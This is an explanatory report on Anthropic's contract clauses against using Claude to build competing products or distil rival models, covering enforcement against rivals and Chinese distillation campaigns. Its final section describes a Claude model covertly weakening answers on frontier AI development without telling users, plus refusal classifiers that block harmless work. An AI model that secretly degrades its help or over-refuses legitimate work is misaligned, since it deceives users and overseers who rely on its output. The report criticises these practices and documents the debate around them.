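# Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing products or train rival models

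## What Anthropic's terms forbid, and how the wording developed

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of large language models that answer questions, write text and computer code, and carry out longer tasks for users. It is a closed laboratory, meaning it sells access to its models but does not release their weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. Individuals mostly use Claude through the Claude.ai website and app. Businesses and developers tend to use the API, which lets their own software send requests to Claude and receive responses.

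Everyone who signs up for Claude agrees not to use it to build products that compete with Anthropic's or to train competing AI models. This clause appears in both of Anthropic's main contracts, the Commercial Terms for businesses and developers and the Consumer Terms for individuals, but the two versions differ in important ways.

Much of the clause's importance comes from distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends a large set of prompts to the stronger model (the "teacher") and collects its responses. The developer then trains a weaker model (the "student") on these pairs, adjusting its parameters until it tends to produce the teacher's response to each prompt. The student gains part of the teacher's ability fairly cheaply, because somebody else has already paid for the research and computing behind the good answers.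 Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed. The competition clause also covers rivals who benefit from Claude without training on its outputs, for instance by having it write their product's code.

### The clause for businesses

The ban for businesses is in section D.4 of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Under part (a), a customer may not access Claude for the purpose of building a competing product or service, unless Anthropic expressly approves. After the word "including", the clause gives two examples, training "competing AI models" and reselling the Services. Part (b) forbids reverse engineering or duplicating the Services, and part (c) forbids supporting a third party's attempt at any of this.

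Part (a) depends on why a company accesses Claude. A company that already competes with Anthropic can have Claude answer its customers' emails without breaking the rule, because it isn't accessing Claude to build its competing product. It breaks the rule if its engineers ask Claude to write that product's code, even if the code doesn't work, because the clause covers attempts.

The contract doesn't define "competing". Section A.1 lets customers power their own products with Claude, so building a product, even an AI product, can't by itself break the ban. The ban applies only if the product competes, presumably with something Anthropic sells, and that range keeps growing. It now includes Claude Code for programming, Claude Design, Claude Science and Claude Security. A start-up that used Claude to build design software may have had no overlap with Anthropic when it signed, but the contract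 has no rule for what happens to it once Claude Design appears.

Training a model is only one example of the conduct that part (a) forbids. Section M.6 provides that the word "including" is not limiting, so part (a) also covers ordinary software that contains no model.

The exception for express approval comes at the end of a long phrase, and a reader could apply it to resale alone, to resale and training, or to all of part (a). The choice makes little difference, since Anthropic can always waive its own rule for a customer. The word "expressly" matters more, because it means a customer can't treat a year of silence from Anthropic as approval. Under section M.3, a delay in exercising a right also does not waive it.

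Part (b) may also cover distillation, if a student model that imitates Claude closely enough counts as a duplicate of the Services. The contract doesn't define "duplicate" either. Part (c) covers intermediaries, such as a data vendor that collects Claude's responses and sells them to a rival laboratory. The vendor doesn't train a model itself, but it supports the laboratory's attempt to do so.

### The clause for individuals

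Item 2 of section 3 in Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect on 8 October 2025, bars individuals from using Claude "to develop any products or services that compete with our Services". An "including" phrase again follows, but this one reads "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models", without the word "competing".

That omission leaves the scope unclear. "Including" normally introduces members of a group already named. On that reading, the clause covers a model only if the model competes with Anthropic's services. But the clause uses the word "any", whereas Anthropic wrote "competing AI models" in the Commercial Terms. A reader comparing the two contracts could conclude that Anthropic treats a consumer's training of any model as competition.

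Read that broadly, the clause would cover a student who asks Claude for help with a regression exercise, because the student is developing a machine learning algorithm. Anthropic is unlikely to want that, since it markets Claude to universities and programmers, so the clause probably covers only competing models. However, a consumer who trains a spam filter on Claude's answers can rely only on that inference.

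Other items in the same list restrict distillation however item 2 is interpreted. Item 4 forbids scraping or harvesting data from the Services, and item 7 forbids access by bots or scripts except through an API key or with Anthropic's explicit permission. Anyone who distilled Claude at scale through a personal account would breach several items.

Where a user lives can also determine which wording applies. In the United Kingdom version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the Services include API keys held by individuals. A British hobbyist who uses the API therefore accepts the wording about "any" models, while an American hobbyist doing the same comes under the Commercial Terms, which refer to "competing AI models".

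### Changes since 2023

The rule goes back at least to Anthropic's *Terms of Service* (2023), a single contract for companies and individuals that took effect on 6 September 2023. It barred users from developing products or services that "supplant or compete with our Services", and already included the phrase about training any algorithms or models. The word "supplant" made the ban broader than "compete" alone would have. A shop that trains a small model on Claude's answers so that it can stop paying for Claude does not compete with Anthropic in any market, but it has supplanted the service for that task.

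Anthropic introduced a separate contract for businesses, the *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), in January 2024. It dropped "supplant" and put "competing" before "AI models", which gave the clause its present wording except on resale. The *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) that took effect on 3 February also dropped "supplant" but kept "any". Anthropic did not change the clause in the *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) of 1 May or in the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) of 13 May for the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

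Neither of those May 2024 contracts banned resale. By 1 May 2025 Anthropic had added "or resell the Services" to its consumer terms for the United Kingdom, and the same words are now in the Commercial Terms. They fit awkwardly there because the clause treats resale as an example of building a competing service, though a reseller is selling an existing one.

### The Usage Policy and the help-centre article

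Both contracts also bind users to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a list of forbidden uses that deals mostly with harms such as weapons, fraud and surveillance. Under platform abuse, Anthropic forbids using outputs to train an AI model without its prior authorization, giving "model scraping" and "model distillation" as examples. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of company policies, dates the current version to 12 November 2026, so the ban on model scraping is still in force. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective 6 June 2024, contained an earlier form of the ban, which covered "prompts and completions" but did not mention distillation by name.

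Neither version contains the word "competing", so the Usage Policy restricts some uses that section D.4 does not. A business that trains a harmless classifier on Claude's outputs complies with D.4 but still needs Anthropic's authorization, because section D.2 makes the Usage Policy part of the contract.

Anthropic comes closest to a general authorization in a help-centre article, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* Near the top, it flatly prohibits training or developing AI models without written permission, citing safety and its own investment. Further down, it tells customers they can train models that don't compete with its own, such as tools for sentiment analysis, content categorization, summarization, information extraction, semantic search and anomaly detection. It prohibits general-purpose chatbots, models for open-ended text generation, the reverse engineering of training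 methods, and "using Outputs as training targets for models".

Taken literally, the item about training targets forbids most of what the permissions allow. A training target is the answer a model learns to produce for a given input. If Claude marks a review "negative" and a classifier learns to give the same mark, Claude's output is the target. Claude's summaries are also targets if a summarizer is trained on them.

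Anthropic probably means models that learn to imitate Claude's answers in general, since the item sits under a sentence about models "competitive with Anthropic's own". The literal wording could still hold if customers may use outputs only as a model's inputs, for example by having Claude invent customer complaints that people then label by hand, but that would rule out the most obvious way to build the tools on Anthropic's own list. The article is weak support for either reading, because Section M.9 of the Commercial Terms lists the documents that make up the agreement and does not include help-centre articles.

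### Three cases

Suppose an online shop sends 50,000 product reviews to Claude through the API, asks it to label each one positive, negative or neutral, and trains a small classifier on the labels. The terms very probably allow this. A tool that sorts the shop's reviews does not compete with Claude, and sentiment analysis is first on Anthropic's list of permitted uses, which ought to count as authorization under the Usage Policy. The shop's case would have been weaker in 2023, when the contract still included the word "supplant". It would also be weaker if an employee had pasted the reviews into a personal Claude.ai account, where the wording about "any" models applies.

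If a company took an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), trained it further on thousands of saved conversations with Claude, and offered the result as a general assistant, it would breach both section D.4 and the Usage Policy. The help-centre article explicitly names general-purpose chatbots. A bank's chatbot that only answers questions about mortgages is harder to classify. It hardly competes with Claude, but it generates free text and learned its answers from Claude's, so it resembles two of the items on the prohibited list. The bank would be wise to get written permission first.

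The remaining case is building a competing product without distillation. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which reads, writes and runs code in a developer's project. Suppose a start-up's programmers use it to write the software for a rival tool that will run on another company's model. They train nothing on Claude's outputs, so neither the Usage Policy's ban on distillation nor the help-centre article applies. They still breach the plain wording of section D.4, because they accessed Claude to build a competing product. They would also be in breach on a personal subscription, because Anthropic applies the Consumer Terms to Claude Code on its Free, Pro and Max plans, and item 2 of those terms covers competing products too.

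If the start-up's tool runs on Claude itself, section A.1 of the contract lets the company power its product with Claude, but section D.4 forbids it to build a competing one. A company in that position needs Anthropic to approve the product, or at least to choose not to enforce the ban.

### OpenAI's and Google's terms

OpenAI's and Google's equivalent clauses restrict only competing models, whereas Anthropic also restricts competing products. OpenAI forbids consumers to use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". It bars business customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, subject to a defined "Permitted Exception". Google's terms for the Gemini API forbid using the service to develop models that compete with it. These clauses would not prevent the start-up from using either company's model to write a rival coding tool, as long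 as it developed no competing model of its own.

Restrictions aimed at competitors are common. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and found that developers use them to keep competitors or particular industries away from their models, as well as to prevent harm. Anthropic's policy at that time listed 69 prohibited uses, the most of any closed developer in the sample. The breadth of its competition clause is consistent with that.

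### Suspension and termination

Anthropic can cut off a business customer by terminating the contract or suspending access, which take effect at very different speeds. Under section I.2, it may terminate without giving a reason on 30 days' notice. If it alleges a material breach, it must describe the breach in a notice, and the customer then has 30 days to fix it. Anthropic can terminate immediately only if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from providing the service.

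Suspension under section I.3 has no such waiting period, so a customer can lose access to Claude within hours while its contract remains in force. Anthropic may suspend some or all of a customer's access when it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer is violating section D.4 or the Usage Policy. It must make "reasonable efforts" to give the customer written notice, but the contract sets no deadline for the notice and no limit on how long the suspension can last. Access should return after the customer cures the problem, "where curable", but it is not obvious how a customer could cure having already trained a model on Claude's outputs.

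A company that offers Claude inside its app can also lose access because of what one of the app's users did with Claude.

Similar rules have applied to customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider. Anthropic's March 2024 terms for Google's Vertex AI platform let it require Google to suspend a customer on the same grounds (Anthropic, 2024). Violations must have been harder to detect there, because Anthropic received data on the volume of use but had no access to prompts or outputs.

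Individuals have less protection. Under the Consumer Terms of October 2025, Anthropic may suspend a user's access at any time without notice, although the United Kingdom version lets users claim for breach of contract if a suspension itself violates the terms. Anthropic has also lowered the threshold for acting under its Usage Policy, from "we learn that you have violated" the policy in June 2024 to "we suspect that you may have violated" it in the current text, which allows measures from a warning to termination. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce such policies, so outsiders tend to learn of a suspension only when Anthropic or the customer makes it public.

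## Access withdrawn from rivals, June 2025 to February 2026

Between June 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic cut off or publicly accused several rivals, and it did not always rely on the competition clause. It cited its terms of service against OpenAI and three Chinese laboratories. It gave commercial reasons for cutting off Windsurf, a coding start-up. It also barred Chinese-controlled companies because of their ownership, regardless of how they used Claude.

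### Windsurf

Windsurf makes a programming tool that runs on other companies' language models. It recommended Claude to its users, although the tool competed with Anthropic's Claude Code. In early June 2025 Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3.x models with "less than five days of notice", according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*. Windsurf stopped offering those models directly to free and trial users, and discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to compensate.

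A few days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, confirmed that these reports were the main reason for the decision, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". But neither OpenAI nor Windsurf had confirmed a sale. *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (van Klinken, 2025) called the move striking because Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew.

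Kaplan also cited a shortage of computing capacity. The news round-up *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview* quotes Anthropic's statement at the time that it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Mohan answered that Windsurf had wanted to pay for full capacity. The shortage and the takeover reports are compatible explanations, because a shortage would force Anthropic to turn some customers down and the reports gave it a reason to choose Windsurf.

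Kaplan did not accuse Windsurf of breaking a rule, though the competition clause, read literally, bars a company from using Claude to build a rival coding tool. Windsurf's users could still run Claude inside the tool, including the new Claude Sonnet 4, if they brought their own API keys, which suggests that Anthropic did not object to the tool itself. The short notice seems inconsistent with Anthropic's standard contract, which requires 30 days' notice for termination without cause, but Windsurf may have negotiated separate terms for its capacity, as large customers often do.

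OpenAI never completed the purchase. Windsurf's executives and key staff went to Google, and the rest of the company merged with Cognition, another maker of coding software.

### OpenAI

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own API access on 29 July 2025, and WIRED reported it on 1 August. This time Anthropic cited its terms. Its spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service" (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

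WIRED described OpenAI's use of Claude rather differently. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and systematically compared it with its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. It compared them on coding, creative writing and responses to safety-sensitive prompts, including ones about self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material.

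Having Claude Code write software for ChatGPT would plainly break the competition clause, but it is less clear whether comparing the two companies' models would. A developer that gives both models the same prompts learns where its own is weaker, which helps it build a better competitor, but developers also need such tests to judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic itself called access for benchmarking and safety evaluation standard industry practice.

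OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, called the comparisons "industry standard" and the decision disappointing, noting that OpenAI had not restricted Anthropic's access to its API. She did not address Nulty's charge about coding tools. Nulty did not allege that OpenAI had distilled Claude by training a model on its outputs.

Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluation. The American Bazaar reported that the promise was to OpenAI specifically, but The Decoder wrote that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify. It is unclear whether OpenAI regained this access.

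### Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* barred companies from using Claude if their ownership puts them under the control of a jurisdiction where Anthropic does not offer its products. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered there. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

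Anthropic justified the rule mainly on national security grounds, arguing that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. It also said such companies could use Claude to advance their own AI through distillation and compete with American firms, so the rule partly serves the same purpose as the competition clause. Unlike that clause, it applies however a company uses Claude. A Chinese-owned toy maker in Singapore loses access even if it only wants help with invoices, while an American laboratory can keep using Claude for anything that does not help it compete.

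### xAI

In January 2026, engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, found that Claude had stopped working in Cursor, a popular code editor that offers models from several developers. The reporter Kylie Robison obtained an email to staff from Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder. Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race* reports that Wu attributed the loss to a new policy that Anthropic was enforcing against all its major competitors. Wu expected productivity to suffer, but Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding* quotes him as adding that it "rly pushes us to develop our own coding product / models".

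The explanation therefore comes from Wu, not Anthropic. It would fit the competition clause, since engineers who use Claude to write a rival laboratory's software are doing what Nulty had accused OpenAI of. But if Anthropic did adopt a general policy toward major competitors, it would be withholding access because of who the customer is, which goes further than the clause.

Anthropic's relations with xAI improved soon afterwards. In May 2026 SpaceX and xAI rented a large share of their computing capacity to Anthropic, which The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* called ironic so soon after the ban. Around the start of September OpenAI withdrew its models from Cursor, which IDC (2026) expected to push SpaceX towards combining Cursor with Grok. By contrast, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would add computing capacity to support Claude in Cursor, according to The State of AI (2026).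 Anthropic was willing to supply a product close to a rival for commercial reasons, much as it had stopped supplying Windsurf for commercial reasons a year earlier.

### The February 2026 accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and Claude's response. It attributes over 13 million of these, roughly four-fifths, to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, generated about 150,000, or less than 1%.

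MiniMax mostly wanted Claude's skill at using software tools and at agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task by itself. Anthropic noticed this campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot's prompts covered coding, data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer.

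DeepSeek's campaign was smaller but more varied. The company asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which gave it worked examples for training. It also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, to use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that score well. And it asked for inoffensive substitute answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored topics.

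Anthropic said the campaigns violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, but did not name a particular clause. It had little need to, because laboratories in China had no right to use Claude for any purpose. Most of its argument concerned security. Anthropic warned that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development. It also argued that distillation makes American export controls on advanced chips look ineffective, because observers credit Chinese laboratories with innovations that partly came from American models.

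Anthropic's identification of the three laboratories relies on the company's own statements, because it published no records that an outsider could check. It expressed high confidence, and said that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms.

Distillation is ordinary practice, so Anthropic's complaint was about its scale, its concealment and who was doing it. Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate in April that distillation is "not inherently nefarious" and that academics commonly distil leading companies' models for research (Toner, 2026). Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who trains open models, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that small American developers used to worry a good deal about terms that forbid distillation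 for competitive purposes, but that the worry faded in 2024. Lambert knew of no action against any of them.

### Later accusations and the US government

In a June 2026 letter to US senators, Anthropic said operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic's count for Alibaba had risen to 151 million, covering May to July. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes campaigns since February to seven Chinese laboratories and gives totals for five. Because the periods differ a lot, the table adds an approximate daily average.

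| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek, which had sent very little traffic in February, was sending more per day than Moonshot, at least during those two weeks. The other two laboratories were MiniMax and SenseTime. Data vendors had sold SenseTime transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

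Some of the conduct went beyond distillation. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training. Those requests included personal and company data that the customers did not know they were sending to an American company. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its model-development infrastructure and to study model architectures. The competition clause covers that use even if Alibaba trained on none of the answers.

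The US government took up the issue in 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo on it. According to Fudan University, he tied the effort to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had called for an information-sharing centre partly to curb distillation by adversaries. Kratsios also defended legitimate distillation, calling it a "vital part" of creating open models, according to LawAI.

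On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory about large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They advised American developers to improve detection, share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The advisory does not penalise the six companies or require American developers to act.

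China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026). Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the paper covered the June letter. That article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who said the whole industry distils models and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian is right that distillation is common practice, as Anthropic concedes, but his point does not address the fake accounts.

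In October Anthropic said that its newer safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to harvest.

### How much the data helps a rival

Lambert made the most concrete estimate of how much the February campaigns could help the laboratories' models. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. By comparison, Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. So the two laboratories had enough data to improve their models meaningfully.

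He still doubted that it was crucial. Adding another model's answers to a training set is tricky, and researchers have often seen it make the student model worse. More importantly, the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student must learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing, and a laboratory can't replace them with Claude's. Beren (2026) reached much the same view in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, drawing on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models because hiring human experts costs far more. Beren wrote that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point, and that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

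This argument is strong against the idea that a laboratory can simply copy Claude, but it leaves out some of the help Claude can give. In reinforcement learning, the student model has to make its own attempts, but a stronger model can supply the tasks and grade the attempts. According to Anthropic's September findings, Zhipu had Claude write tasks and judge its models' outputs, and Alibaba used Claude to develop its training environments.

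Lambert was also writing before the larger campaigns came to light. On his assumption about tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 75 to 190 times the Olmo 3 set. The benefit would not have grown in proportion, because more data of the same kind brings diminishing returns. Still, Alibaba seems unlikely to have kept up the effort for three months for a negligible gain.

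Anthropic says its research found that distillation can substantially improve a model's coding, reasoning and use of tools with fewer exchanges than these laboratories collected. It says a distilled model can also help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contain very little about those subjects. These are the most direct findings available, but Anthropic gave no figures, and it has a commercial and political interest in the conclusion.

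The three US agencies went further and called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI strategy, "not merely a supplement". They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which indicate how much the companies wanted the data but don't establish how much they gained from it. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before GPT-5, so GPT-5 could at most have contributed to later updates. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, treats distillation as only one of three ways for Chinese laboratories to close the gap, alongside obtaining more computing power and industrial espionage.

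*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on the computing power available to train it. Lambert also thinks Chinese laboratories distil so much because they are short of chips, and buying another model's answers is a way to rent computing power that somebody else has already assembled.

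Most of these writers expect distillation to narrow the gap more than reverse it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a laboratory catch up, and that overtaking requires better algorithms and data of its own. Lambert thinks overtaking is unlikely but not impossible, since Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus. He attributes that lead largely to how well Anthropic had distilled Opus into Sonnet. Wildeford points out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that AI systems increasingly do AI research, so a laboratory that only catches up may also have a better starting point for building its next model.

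## Safeguards against rival model development in Claude Fable 5, and the dispute that followed

Anthropic had mostly dealt with rivals by closing their accounts, which works only if it knows who they are. With Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, it also tried to make the model less useful to anyone building rival models.

Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The two have the same weights, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted partners and added safeguards to Fable 5, mainly because of what the model can do in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic disclosed the restriction on AI development on page 13 of a 319-page system card, the document a laboratory publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The company has since rewritten that passage, but the software developer Simon Willison quoted the original in *If Claude Fable stops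 helping you, you'll never know* (2026).

Anthropic announced that Claude would be less effective on requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", its term for work on the most capable large language models. The examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems that feed a model text in the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for spreading training over many chips, and the design of those chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would not tell users that it had weakened the answers.

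Anthropic pointed out that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models. It argued that a technical barrier would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". This is a fair point, since contracts do little to stop a company that uses fake accounts.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those organizations could still be large. If they sent as much traffic as the average customer, the restriction would weaken Claude's responses to roughly a third of their requests. The true share is probably lower, since AI developers tend to be heavy users.

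### How the hidden safeguards worked

Anthropic named three methods as examples but did not say which it had used. The simplest is prompt modification, in which software changes a user's request before it reaches Claude. The software might add an instruction to answer only in general terms, and the user would never see the altered version.

Steering vectors alter the numbers that each layer of a language model uses to represent text. Researchers can subtract the average numbers for detailed answers from the average for vague ones to get a direction, *v*, that corresponds to vagueness. Adding *αv* to the model's numbers *h* while it is writing makes the answer vaguer, and a larger *α* makes the effect stronger.

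Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is a form of extra training that takes relatively little compute. Developers leave the model's original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on, which they can switch on for some requests and off for others. An add-on trained on mediocre answers about chip design would make Claude worse at chip design whenever the add-on was switched on.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, early prototypes of these interventions made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and produced what looked like distress. Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched.

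The safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation were visible from the start. They rely on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. Anthropic would therefore notify a laboratory it suspected of distilling Claude, but not an engineer asking about training infrastructure.

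Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to speed up a training program and the result is disappointing. If she knows Opus 4.8 wrote the code, she can try another model. If the safeguard is hidden, she can't tell whether her idea was bad, Claude made an ordinary mistake, or Anthropic weakened the answer. Anyone measuring Fable 5's skill at AI research would have the same problem, because a low score might reflect the safeguard.

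### The objections and Anthropic's reversal

Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who had estimated the value of distilled data, was one of the harshest critics. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Interconnects, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to block biology and cybersecurity requests openly. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without his knowledge "categorically misaligned", and wrote that he could no longer trust it for his own work building models. He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research too. Because it hadn't, he thought the measure was more about protecting Anthropic's lead than about safety.

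Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, worried about the credibility of AI safety in general. He called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behavior, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Some safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected. Willison thought Anthropic's concern about AI speeding up its own development sounded rather like science fiction, and he disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its answers to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

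Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the release. It apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) quotes a fuller statement. In it, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time, because users can probe it, presumably by rewording a request until it gets through. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, it said, so it could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

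This is a plausible engineering reason, but Anthropic did not apply it consistently. On the same day, it launched visible biology classifiers and accepted many false positives from them. A reporter who asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" was moved to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic could have launched an equally crude visible filter for AI development.

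It has now done roughly that. In Anthropic's apps, users can see when a flagged request falls back to Opus 4.8. On the API, Claude refuses the request and returns a reason, unless the developer has set up an automatic fallback. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 gives users noticeably weaker help with difficult work. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a software engineering test, Anthropic reports scores of 29.3% for Fable 5 and 13.4% for Opus 4.8. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored only 5.7%, so a rival sent to Opus 4.8 still got very good help. The fallback makes more sense as a way to slow frontier development than to enforce the contract, since the competition clause covers every Claude model.

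Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the original plan a serious mistake but defended the restriction itself. He thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable, even if some of those reasons were competitive.

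### What applies now

The restriction was still in place in late November 2026. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* lists "frontier_llm" as a refusal category for requests that could help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic says its commercial terms restrict. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can also trigger this refusal.

Customers pay for these refusals even when Claude writes nothing. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused request containing 100,000 tokens of code costs about $1. To discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, Anthropic charges for refusals, but only in categories where it measures few false positives. If its measurements are right, there are considerably fewer false positives than it predicted in June. By comparison, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in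 August to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

A false positive can also affect later answers. If a developer uses Anthropic's automatic fallback, subsequent requests in the same conversation usually go straight to the weaker model for about an hour.

The guide's "reasoning_extraction" category partly covers distillation, which has no category of its own. The category applies when a user asks Claude to reproduce its internal reasoning, which is valuable for training a student model. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for these requests, so the refusal normally stands.

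It is less clear whether the restriction on frontier LLM development applies to Fable 5.2, the latest version. The guide names Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 among the models with classifiers but does not mention 5.2, which came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September mentions biology and cybersecurity in its summary of the safeguards for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, highlight the same two fields. Anthropic does not announce in any of these documents that it has dropped the restriction, and the guide may be out of date. The competition clause applies to Fable 5.2 in any case.

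### The case for restricting capability transfer

Anthropic's main safety argument is that a rival can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. A student model trained only on programming examples may become much better at programming without learning when to refuse. It also cannot copy Fable 5's classifiers, because they are separate from the model. A rival could build its own safeguards, so the strength of the argument depends on the rival. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

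Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse, and it can suspend an account that it considers dangerous. It can do neither with a model that runs on a rival's servers or a stranger's computer. The rival may monitor its own users, but nobody can monitor every copy of an open-weight model.

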